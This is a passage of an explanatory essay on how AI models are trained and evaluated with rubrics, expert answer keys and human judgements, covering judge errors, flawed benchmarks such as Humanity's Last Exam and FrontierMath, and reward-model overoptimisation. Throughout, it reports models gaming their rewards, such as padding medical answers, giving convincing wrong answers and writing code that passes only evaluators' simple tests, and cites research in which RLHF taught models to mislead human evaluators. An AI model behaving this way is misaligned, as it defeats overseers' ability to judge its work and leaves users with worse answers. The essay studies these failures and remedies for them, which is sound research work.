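- In 29%, the judge accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim, for instance a general remark about bleeding where the criterion required a warning about blood thinners.

The first type of mistake does not come from a missing instruction, because the judges already had instructions to accept a criterion only if the answer met all of its parts. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes across the types as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was almost the same for both.

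Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether a judge's credit depends on what the answer contains. In one case, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers judged correct during training and had another model delete everything that met a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of the credit it had given to the intact answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. When the model deleted only generic statements, the judges gave 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore reduced credit more than deleting generic statements did, but much less than it should have.

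The training judge's score keeps rising while quality falls, so developers need another sign of when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found one that requires no further judge. They showed the model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the same model was to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training. However, this signal cannot reveal a fault in the rubric, because it uses the rubric as its standard.

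### Higher scores for worse answers

The rubrics used to train the medical model with the strong judge had such a fault. The three models on the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 questions. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The same models gave both sets of verdicts, so a weak judge cannot explain the reversal.

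Training had made the answers nearly three times as long. On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated them 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% rewarded the absence of errors and unwanted material. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. Hand-written objectives for robots had the same problem when they omitted attributes.

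The reversal is less dramatic than it seems because even the judges without the rubric had written criteria. They were instructed to rate five qualities, including conciseness, and to mark down long answers that got several things wrong. The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted material. Among the HealthBench questions with a clear winner, a majority of judges preferred the trained model on 68% when they had the rubric and the original model on 57% when they did not. Each of the main training runs was also done only once, so it is unclear how much the results would change if the runs were repeated.

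*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a larger gap, over three runs of each method. It trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on a summed rubric and then scored its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of HealthBench's criteria for a question that an answer meets. Appropriateness uses a separate set of physicians' criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

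### Missing criteria or additive scoring

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to criteria missing from the rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the scores for separate criteria, which lets an answer make up for a missed emergency with advice nobody asked for. Its remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

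In the chest-pain example, the ambulance advice and the first answer's three minor points could form one group worth 8, and the other six minor points could form a second group worth 6. The first answer still scores 8/14. The answer that omits the ambulance advice drops from 9/14 to 6/14, because its three minor points in the first group no longer count.

Grouping also changes what is worth learning. If the model meets each criterion independently, with probability p, then the reward for becoming more likely to meet criterion i is:

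$$\frac{\text{weight of the group}}{\text{total weight}} \times \text{product of the } p \text{ of the other criteria in the group}$$

Suppose the model recommends an ambulance 10% of the time and makes each of the three companion points 90% of the time. Under the sum, improving the ambulance advice raises the reward five times as much as an equal improvement in a companion point. Under grouping, it raises the reward nine times as much, because a companion point counts only when the response also recommends an ambulance.

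Grouping can also be too strict. An answer that gives the ambulance advice but only two of its three companion points scores 7/14 under the sum and 0 under grouping, so grouping ranks it below the answer that never mentions an ambulance.

The full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a sentence naming something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The researchers compared it with several simpler changes:

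| Reward used to train the 4B model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with answers limited to half the length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum, with one missing criterion added | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
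| Full method | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Full method, with the missing criterion added | 35.3 | 43.1 |

In the experiment, heavier weights on critical criteria did not improve appropriateness, and neither did shorter answers. Heavier weights would fix the chest-pain example, where a weight of 7 for the ambulance advice would put the safe answer ahead by 10/16 to 9/16.

The evidence supports both explanations about equally. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Keeping additive scoring but adding one criterion, which asked the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2. The full method and the added criterion together recovered 17.1 points, close to the 19.0-point sum of their separate gains. Missing criteria and additive scoring therefore look like largely separate problems, and fixing only one leaves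 most of the lost points unrecovered.

Both tests are confounded. The added criterion rewards nearly the same thing that the appropriateness test measures, which gave it an unfair advantage, so the paper excludes it from its own method. The full method has a similar advantage in the dispute over causes, because its failure clauses forbid things that no criterion had mentioned. In science, grouping or an overall mark alone recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the full method, so the wording matters more there. In creative writing, training on the sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

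Even the best row in the table is 11 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one used for InstructGPT, narrows the gap. With a moderate penalty, the full method reached 48.0 on appropriateness and kept a coverage of 30.5. The summed rubric needed a penalty four times as strong to reach 49.3, and its coverage fell to 28.4, barely above the untrained model's.

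AI models, not clinicians, gave all of these scores. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.62 on a measure of agreement with physicians' marks, close to the average physician's 0.65, though physicians disagree a good deal with each other. The gap was wider on complex answers, at 0.45 against 0.57. Appropriateness also fell under the sum when scored by another judge, from the same family as the one used in training, but only from 78.0 to 69.8.

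The judges disagreed even on whether the full method had improved the model. When comparing whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the model trained with the full method over the untrained model in about two thirds of the cases it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80%. Blind comparisons by physicians would be a better test, and the paper lists human studies as a next step.

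### Changing the rubric before or during training

Other researchers try to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the rubric as written but ignores a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each training step. All the answers compared at that step are scored on the same remaining criteria. A superficial trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy list to look well organised, then no longer raises the score every time.

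Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On scientific questions, a stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with about half the criteria dropped. Late in training, the gain from dropout reached 7 points on those questions and 3 points on a difficult part of HealthBench. The peak scores differed much less, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from dropout. Dropout also cannot supply a criterion that nobody wrote, because on average it rewards the same things as the full rubric.

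Adversarial rubric generation is meant to find a rubric's missing criteria before training begins. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent writes an answer that meets the whole rubric but has a serious defect. A second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The agents do this for up to seven rounds. For example, if a rubric about the capital of France checks only for Paris, an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the third agent adds a check for location.

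The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that an AI wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. On one set of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking agent only described possible defects instead of writing out a defective answer.

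Models trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length and style. The researchers call this indirect evidence that their method reduces exploitation. They also warn that the judge's mistakes in confirming defects can end up in the rubric. An attacking agent can miss loopholes because it searches for only a few rounds, while the model in training gets many thousands of attempts. Marklund and colleagues' point about loopholes in fixed objectives also applies here.

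Fan and Yoon instead revise criteria during training, based on the model's current answers. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". Their judge also scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it, and counts only the lowest of the three scores. The method improved results on the difficult HealthBench questions by 2.5 to 3.2 points. The revisions may clarify a criterion but not change what it requires, so this method also depends on the original rubric containing the right criteria.

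### The case for criteria that people can read

Researchers could diagnose these failures because they could read the criteria. They counted how much weight went to avoiding errors, deleted the content that one criterion required, and added a single criterion to measure its effect. None of this is possible with a reward model that has learned an overall impression of quality from comparisons. If a physician objects to what a rubric rewards, the developers can find and change the criterion responsible. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics can train better models than an AI judge's overall mark.

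In medicine, however, an AI judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall mark did about as well as the full method. Much of a rubric's value may therefore come from giving the judge specific things to look for, and a developer could keep the written criteria without adding up their scores. But an overall mark doesn't show which criterion earned the credit.

People also have to review the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 questions, about 26 for each. At that rate, their 12,519 medical training questions would have more than 300,000 criteria, far too many for a team of physicians to check one by one. A general criterion that applies to every question takes much less work to review, and one such criterion recovered 8.2 points of appropriateness. But a reviewer who doesn't know that an hour of chest tightness can be an emergency won't notice that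 the list of criteria fails to mention an ambulance.

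## The limits of expert supervision

Developers bring in specialists wherever the work depends on knowing the subject. A physician, for example, would notice that a medical answer failed to mention calling an ambulance. Experts write answer keys and rubrics, grade answers that no program can grade, and take part in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful behaviour out of a system. In a red-team test about poisons, a toxicologist is needed to tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous.

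### The cost and supply of experts

Demand for experts rises as models improve, because a test that every leading model passes cannot show which is best, and writing a harder test takes rarer knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects, all harder than the popular exams on which leading models were scoring over 90%. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, but most of the accepted questions earned only co-authorship of the paper.

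A question had to defeat several leading models before a human reviewer saw it. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take longer than five minutes. Even at five minutes per question, reviewing each one once would take almost 1,100 hours.

Problems in research mathematics take much longer. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the research organisation Epoch AI's test, which more than 60 mathematicians worked on. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one of its problems. The best models solved less than 2% of them in November 2024. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was solving 87% of the main set and 88% of the hardest tier in a corrected version. Within 19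 months, the test had lost most of its power to distinguish strong models from weak ones.

When a problem has no answer key, experts have to grade every new answer a model produces. In the second round of First Proof, a test with ten hard mathematical problems, two or three referees reviewed the AI answers to each problem and graded them from essentially flawless to rejected, according to Harvard FAS. Programming problems can come with automatic tests, but somebody has to check the tests. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI kept 500, so it needed about ten expert reviews for each problem in the final set.

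### Errors in expert answer keys

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, used one of its agents and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the share of contradicted answers as 29%, and FutureHouse put the margin of error at 3.7 points.

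One disputed question is how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine can be used after it is opened in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the US standard as allowing an hour only for vials, and an independent expert agreed that staff should use an ampoule immediately.

Phan and colleagues then reviewed a biology, chemistry and health subset themselves and reported 18%. They used several reviewers per question and let the question's author reply to objections. They also worked out what the figure would have been if a single objection had been enough:

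| Questions | What counted against an answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology (FutureHouse) | Published research contradicts it | 29% |
| Biology, chemistry and health (Phan and colleagues) | One expert dissents | 25% |
| Biology, chemistry and health (Phan and colleagues) | Experts still disagree after several reviews and the author's reply | 18% |
| Sample of 300 from all subjects (Phan and colleagues) | Experts still disagree after the author's reply | 15.4% |

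Most of the gap between 29% and 18% therefore comes from the rule for settling disputes. There are good reasons to hear from a question's author. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search cannot confirm. But authors have an interest in defending their questions, and an answer that only its author can confirm is a weak standard for anyone else. The 15.4% comes from a second sample, which Phan and colleagues drew after auditing an earlier sample of 300 and removing or revising questions with similar faults.

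Requiring questions that leading models got wrong probably made the errors more common. When a question's answer key is wrong, a model's correct answer is marked incorrect, so the question easily passes this filter. If 4% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and no model happened to match one, all 2,800 would be among the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers, making up about 22% of them. Reviewers with five minutes per solution would not catch them all.

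*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, leaving 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and marking 689 as uncertain. Many revisions corrected only the explanation, which isn't scored, so these figures don't show how many answers were wrong. The changes in models' scores are more informative. GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on text-only questions with a revised question or answer, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on all text-only questions. If its score on the other text-only questions stayed the same, those with a revised question or answer make up about 26% of the text-only set. Most other models' results imply nearly the same share, though some of these revisions only fixed formatting.

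FrontierMath had more careful reviewers but even more errors. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later gave the original estimate as 7%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of what must have been 350. The hardest tier was no worse than the rest, with 19 of its 50 problems corrected or removed, compared with 128 of the other 300.

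Part of the rise from 5% to 42% may come from how errors were defined and from chance. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, the early second review covered only 35 problems and found two wrong answers, six cases of missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess. Counting the missing assumptions as errors raises the early rate to 23%, still little more than half of 42%. The first reviewers must also have missed a good deal. Even one of Epoch's published sample problems contained a nonsensical formula. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed it out, apparently before anyone else had reported it, and the problem's author confirmed the mistake.

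In 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. That rate applies only to the audited problems. If all the other problems in the full set of 500 were sound, the overall rate would be 16%.

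OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports serious faults in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, in some cases because the tests accept only one way of writing the code. This is a share of all the public tasks, so the fair comparison is with the 16%.

Errors of this size do not necessarily invalidate comparisons between models. When FrontierMath was corrected, scores rose for all models but their rankings stayed similar. The errors do more harm when the answer key is used to reward a model, because wherever the key is wrong, the model earns nothing for the right answer and can earn full marks for a wrong one.

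### What agreement between experts shows

Some disputes over an answer key have no clear resolution. For every question that failed their first check, Zhai and colleagues labelled the official answer right, wrong or undecided. In biology and medicine, they judged 59% right and 38% wrong, and left very few undecided. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left roughly two thirds to three quarters undecided. Specialists the team lacked might settle some of these, but others depend on conventions the questions did not state.

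Physicians also disagree when they grade. Phan and colleagues cite a finding by HealthBench's developers that expert physicians often disagree about complex health topics. The main AI judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* agreed with physicians' marks almost as well as the average physician did, but that is a fairly low standard when physicians disagree this often.

High agreement would not prove that the physicians were right, either. Suppose two physicians mark answers as safe or unsafe, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so they agree on 82% of answers. Now suppose a second pair trained on an outdated guideline that makes them both wrong on the same 20% of answers, and each is wrong alone on another 9%. They also agree on 82%, but each is right only 71% of the time. The agreement rate would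 not reveal which pair was more accurate, and asking more physicians who had trained on the same guideline would not help.

Disagreement is more informative when a question has one right answer. Two physicians who give different verdicts cannot both be right, so a pair who disagree on 18% of answers can average at most 91% accuracy. This limit does not hold for fuzzy tasks, where two different treatment plans may both be good. A majority vote can also discard the right answer, as would have happened if the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had outvoted the colleague who knew the old paper.

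### Tasks that no single expert covers

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, looked at some FrontierMath problems and said that they were outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. Medical expertise is also divided by specialty. A breathless patient may have a disease of the heart, lungs, blood or nerves, and a cardiologist who can rule out the heart may be unable to tell which of the other three is responsible.

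*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy when each specialist can judge only their own field. Each question has K options, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. The organiser picks an option at random and asks the specialist for that field whether it is the answer. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no rules out one option. Because the organiser picked at random, the option ruled out is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

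A model that answers correctly never chooses the marked option. When it answers wrongly, its choice coincides with the marked option once in K − 1 times on average. If m is the rate at which the model chooses the marked option, its accuracy A is therefore:

$$A = 1 - (K-1)\,m$$

Yin and colleagues write the formula as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q is the rate at which the model avoids the marked option. Replacing q with 1 − m gives the same result.

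Suppose specialists have marked one wrong option in each of 300 four-option breathlessness cases, and the model chooses the marked option in 30 of them. Then m is 0.1 and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. The model avoided the marked option in 90% of cases, but this is not its accuracy, since random guessing would avoid that option 75% of the time.

The estimate is right on average, but it varies more than one based on full answers. With n labels, the two variances are:

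$$\text{full answers: } \frac{A(1-A)}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong options: } \frac{(A+K-2)(1-A)}{n}$$

If a model is 70% accurate on 300 cases with four options each, the standard deviation of its estimated accuracy is 2.6 percentage points with full answers and 5.2 with wrong-option labels. Dividing one variance by the other shows that the organiser needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many wrong-option labels for the same precision, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is 3.9 times as many in this example, or about 1,157 labels, and 71 times as many with 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time.

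In practice the organiser also gets some full answers, because a quarter of the specialists in a four-option test will say yes. About 400 cases would yield 100 full answers and 300 options identified as wrong. Yin and colleagues combine the two resulting estimates, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. For a model with 70% accuracy, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, the same as an estimate from about 178 full answers. Needing more cases is worthwhile if nobody can supply full answers and each specialist has to answer only one yes-or-no question.

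Yin and colleagues' experiments matched the theory. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the average standard deviation was 1.5 points with 300 full answers and 2.7 with 300 wrong options. On Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, the figures were 7.1 and 16.5, although there were 15 times as many wrong-option labels as full answers. The researchers also used wrong-option labels to choose between ways of organising an AI agent's work. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three tests, though the researchers reported whichever of two versions of the signal had done better.

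No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the wrong-option labels from known answers, so the results confirm the arithmetic but do not show how reliably a cardiologist can rule out the heart. Suppose that the specialist wrongly ruled out the correct answer in 5% of the cases with a marked option. With four options, a model that is right 70% of the time would then score 61%, and a model that is right 95% of the time would score 81%. The same share of errors in an ordinary answer key would lower the better model's score by at most 5 points. The bias, which more labels would not remove, is larger here because the formula multiplies every choice of a marked option by three, and the best models choose the correct answer most often.

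The method also needs someone to write a list of options that contains the right answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work can take this form. When software fails for an unknown reason, for instance, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault lies in theirs. But two components that each work correctly alone may cause a fault together, just as an otherwise safe heart drug may cause breathlessness in a patient with a particular lung disease. Every specialist could then truthfully rule out their own field.

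### AI models that check the experts

Experts found many of the errors in these answer keys with help from AI. FutureHouse's agent searched the literature, and Epoch's AI-assisted review flagged problems for people to examine. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times and looked for extreme disagreement with the official answer. OpenAI used o3's repeated failures to choose which problems its engineers would review. With six engineers per problem, that took at least 828 reviews instead of 3,000 for the full set. AI can therefore help a limited number of experts check more work, though people still made the final decisions in these cases.

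However, checking only where a model disagrees with the answer key cannot find errors they share. If the key and the model both allow an hour for the ampoule, the model gets the mark and nobody looks again. Similarly, an audit of problems that o3 kept failing will rarely find a test that accepts broken code, because a model passes such tests easily. So it is unsurprising that scores rose after the corrections to both Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. Many of the old keys were wrong, but the searches were also much better at finding errors that had lowered models' scores than errors that had raised them.

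Experts who work without seeing AI output can find the shared errors, provided they check questions at random, including those that models appear to get right. Phan and colleagues did something close to this when they recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of their questions in full. This method loses most of the time that AI saves, so developers can use it only on a sample. It also becomes less useful once the questions are too hard for the people checking them.

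Mathematicians can avoid part of the problem with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes verifying proofs written in ordinary language as "extremely labor intensive" and uses Lean for a set of 68 problems instead. A person no longer needs to check the proof but must still check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Volunteers and researchers had already formalised 50 of the statements, and Epoch had an AI write the other 18. Epoch's staff have reviewed those 18 and found no mistakes so far, but warn that they are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

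## How training amplifies errors in human judgement

A computer can verify a Lean proof, but people have to judge most of what AI systems produce, often with only a few minutes for each answer. Some of their verdicts will be wrong. The number of mistakes matters less than whether they favour a particular kind of bad answer, because training makes the favoured kind more common.

### Random and systematic errors

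Suppose two groups of reviewers approve or reject an AI medical assistant's answers. The first group is good at spotting obvious mistakes but misses convincing ones. The second gets a random 20% of its verdicts wrong.

| Answers before training | Share | Approval by reviewers who fall for convincing answers | Approval by reviewers who err at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 80% | 80% |
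| Wrong but convincing | 5% | 90% | 20% |
| Plainly wrong | 65% | 10% | 20% |

Before training, the reviewers who fall for convincing answers look better than the random group. They approve 35% of all answers, and 69% of the answers they approve are correct. The random group approves 38%, and 63% of those are correct. The first group also gives the right verdict more often, 83% of the time compared with 80%.

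Training reverses this. A policy that maximises approval from the random group gives only correct answers, because those earn 80% approval and all others earn 20%. A policy that maximises approval from the other group gives only convincing wrong answers, which earn 90% approval. A developer who watched only the approval rate would see it rise from 35% to 90% and conclude that training had gone very well.

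Hiring more reviewers helps only with random errors. If nine reviewers vote independently and each is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. But if each reviewer has a 90% chance of approving a convincing wrong answer, the majority approves it 99.9% of the time.

Random errors therefore mostly increase the number of judgements developers need to collect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. They then repeated the training with random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. The quality of the best answers grew with the number of comparisons according to the same law, although the fit was a little looser. The noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so it mostly changed labels on close calls. Changing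 a third of the labels regardless of how close the call was would probably have done more damage.

Random errors are more dangerous when there are few judgements to learn from. If a reward model is trained on three comparisons about blood thinners and two of them are mistaken, it may repeat the mistake every time it scores an answer on the subject, turning random human errors into a systematic error in the model.

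### Why quality rises before it falls

Training rarely pushes a policy all the way to maximum approval. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one used for InstructGPT, the best achievable policy is:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's probability grows with its reward, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty and a stronger push. Taking the approval rates of the reviewers who fall for convincing answers as the rewards gives the following results:

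| Penalty β | Correct | Wrong but convincing | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 12% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 21% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 31% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 55% | 86% |
| 0.025 | 10% | 90% | 89% |

At first, training improves the answers by removing those that are plainly wrong. Once few of those remain, training can raise approval further only by replacing correct answers with convincing wrong ones. Approval rises throughout, as the proxy did in the recommender example.

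In this example the reward reproduces the reviewers' verdicts exactly. A real reward model adds errors of its own, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton isolated in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people to label comparisons, trained other reward models on those labels, and optimised a policy against the trained models. As optimisation continued, the gold model's score, which served as the measure of true quality, rose and then fell. This pattern is known as reward-model overoptimisation. Rubric rewards with a weak judge later produced a similar pattern.

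Drift from the starting model is measured here by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm in InstructGPT's penalty. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gain in true quality under reinforcement learning follows this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In this formula α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the penalty above. The curve peaks where log d equals α/β − 1. When d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak, the curve returns to zero, which means the policy is no better than at the start. In one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the reward model, keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. The constants changed smoothly enough with the reward model's size that the height of the peak could be predicted.

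The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits them when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for answer length did not stop quality from declining and may have made the decline worse.

How far a developer can safely optimise depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad and colleagues proved an upper limit on the average gain in true quality, under the assumption that the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

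$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. When K is smaller than the logarithmic term, the developer could gain by optimising further. When K is larger, the amount of data is the limit, and more optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

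The returns on more data diminish quickly. Under a simplified rule, the gain grows with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion (1,000⁴). In the experiments, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this rule explained 99% of the variation in peak quality for the smallest reward model, compared with 80% for a rule based on √M.

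In both Gao's and Aouad's experiments, the model that defined true quality also supplied the labels, so the labels contained no systematic error. The experiments therefore measured only how badly a reward model can misrepresent its judges, and they can't show what happens when the judges are wrong.

### Evaluators misled after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested people on two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

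The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, for the reading task and gave them three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience evaluated the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The evaluators saw answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

The RLHF rewards imitated human judgement. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two answers, and another was trained on human judgements of arguments about similar questions. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

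RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but the evaluators approved more of their answers:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

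The false-positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The error rates show how hard the reading task was in three minutes. Random guessing would have given an error rate of 50%. The evaluators did only a little better than that before the model was trained, and they did worse after it was trained with the task-specific reward.

After training, the reading model's made-up evidence was more plausible and its answers contradicted themselves less often. The trained model's programs were harder to read but passed more of the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its faulty program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set. Inattention probably doesn't explain these results, since evaluators spent slightly longer on each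 of the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the original model's).

Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for true correctness and had people evaluate answers to 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than when the reward imitated human judgement. The comparison is imperfect for the reading task because the new reward ignored the arguments, which remained unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. Even so, a developer who relied on approval alone would have rejected the training that made the models more accurate.

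A later re-examination of the code cast doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. As a result, the trained model could rarely work out the right answer. The reward models never received the passage, so the reward could not measure whether an answer was right.

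Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, restoring the full passages and using a newer language model that reasoned step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but it can't fully explain the original decline, contrary to one of their claims.

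*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who argued that many companies also train on shortened texts. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people in a hurry cannot check a long article either. But their paper had presented the set-up as ordinary RLHF, without mentioning that the texts were shortened or that the reward model could not see the passage.

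Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands. It shows what can happen when rewards are computed without the correct answers, but not how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The programming result is more robust. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

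### Judging from part of what happened

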